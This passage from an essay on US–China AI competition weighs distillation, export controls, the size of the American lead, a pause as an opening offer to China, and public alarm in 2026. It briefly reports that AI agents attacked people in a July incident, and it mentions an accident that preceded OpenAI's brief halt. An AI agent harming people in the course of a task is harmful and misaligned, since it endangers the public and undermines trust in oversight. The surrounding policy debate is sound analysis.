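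So the size of the lead matters a great deal, and estimates of it change quickly. In July, Anthropic said that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Seth (2026) reported the claim in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, along with the company's request for tighter export controls. By late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind as export controls and a crackdown on distillation took effect.

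Comparisons of released models may also understate the gap. Siegler notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI have held models back, and outsiders can't measure a model they can't use.

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that a better question is how large the gap between American and Chinese models would be if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a home-grown part, from domestic chips, researchers and data, and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. The second part should grow more slowly when American progress slows.

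American companies can slow down for much longer before China catches up if their slowdown also slows China. Suppose half of China's progress is home-grown and the other half depends on the pace of American companies. If those companies slow to half speed, China slows to three-quarters speed. A nine-month gap then takes 36 months to close instead of 18, and the total delay doubles from nine months to 18. The true gain would probably be smaller, because China could keep learning from existing American models until it caught up.

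Tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves the most attention because it may matter a lot and companies can act to prevent it. Stopping it could gain time without a new treaty. Chip supply depends more on politics. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes Washington as torn between trading its technology controls for concessions and enforcing them strictly, and says the most likely result is something in between.

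In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but doubts that the lead is worth as much as Amodei assumes. It is unclear which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long, or how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Factories, energy, engineers and alliances matter too. If AI becomes powerful enough to make these irrelevant, Bauschard asks why anyone should expect the United States still to control it. If a country could survive a short period in second place, it could slow down by more than its lead.

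Another weakness of the rule is that it can slow only the country in the lead. China has no lead to give up, so by the same reasoning it could never slow down, however alarming the evidence became. A country that is behind would have reason to slow down only if there were an agreement, or if the danger were great enough to make stopping alone worthwhile.

### A pause as an opening offer

The AI Futures Project rejects the idea of relying on the American lead. Lifland expects safety to take many years of slower development and points out that the lead is far shorter than that. If five years were necessary, a nine-month lead would provide 15% of the time. Getting most of the time would then require an international deal, which Amodei's plan treats as an optional third step.

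Lifland therefore wants an early pause partly to show China that the United States is serious, followed by a determined attempt to negotiate. If the talks failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to build superintelligence regardless, American companies would resume, moving as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei recommends something close to this fallback from the start. The two disagree about how much time is needed and about whether to use part of the American lead to find out what China would accept.

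Whether an early pause is worth the gamble depends on how much it raises the chance of a deal and how much it lowers the chance of a good outcome if no deal follows. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 80% with a deal and 50% without one, and that a pause which fails to produce a deal lowers the 50% to 45%. If the chance of a deal without the pause is 10%, the overall chance of a good outcome is 53%. The pause improves on that if it raises the chance of a deal above about 23%.

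If Amodei is right that careful work at home can make AI fairly safe, the figures without a deal are 75% and 70%, and the pause would have to raise the chance of a deal from 10% to 55%. Someone who thinks a domestic slowdown will mostly work should therefore require much stronger evidence about China before supporting a pause as a signal.

Amodei has argued that researchers learn more from a slowdown when the models are more capable. If so, giving up a month of the lead over China now may improve safety less than giving it up next year. It may help diplomacy more, though, because China would have less ground to make up before a later agreement kept it in second place.

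Evidence about Chinese intentions could settle much of this, and some of it is obtainable. Lifland's view would gain support if Beijing offered to limit its own training runs or let foreign inspectors into its data centres, or if a Chinese company held back a model after an American one had done so. Signs of a state programme to build superintelligence, or faster Chinese work during an American pause, would support Amodei's view. Whether China ever uses the new channel to report an incident in one of its own laboratories would be a smaller test.

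The evidence so far is mixed, and most of it took little effort to produce. Xi's speeches suggest that China is open to coordination, while Alibaba's investment plans suggest racing, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that China has joined a race to superintelligence at all. OpenAI's stop in the summer was a poor test because it lasted only two weeks, covered only some of one company's training and followed an embarrassing accident. The American government has not offered to limit its own companies in return for Chinese limits, so nobody knows whether China would refuse. Tightening the chip controls while asking for cooperation also makes a refusal harder to interpret, since China might refuse because it wants to win the race or because it resents the terms.

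### Public alarm

Most Americans already wanted caution before AI agents attacked anyone. Roussel and colleagues cite a Future of Life Institute finding that 64% believed nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for that position, but the researchers say a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated the finding. In 2023, about 60% supported the institute's proposed six-month pause, and 43% of respondents to a YouGov poll were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction.

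Those majorities did not produce a pause, probably because people can favour one without caring enough to change their vote. Far more people were paying attention in September 2026. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) shows 172 million views for the post in which Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. The post contained no test result, though Coxon had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

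Technical findings moved officials a little. Within weeks of the July attack, before most of the public was alarmed, the White House had a plan to vet models. But the appeals to keep Congress in session came after Coxon's post, and Trump signed the Accord three weeks later. Berkowitz attributes politicians' sudden interest to the approaching election and suggests that the companies were trying to avoid a crackdown whose terms they had not chosen.

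The effects of the incidents and of public alarm are hard to separate, since the alarm drew on the incidents, and Coxon's warning might have reached far fewer people if nothing had gone wrong in July. The order of events suggests that officials had a reason to act because of the evidence and had to act quickly because of pressure from voters. Fallout from nuclear tests had a similar effect, but governments at that time could calm the public by moving the tests underground. In 2026 the quickest thing a worried government could offer was an audit, which Trump could offer without asking any company to build more slowly.
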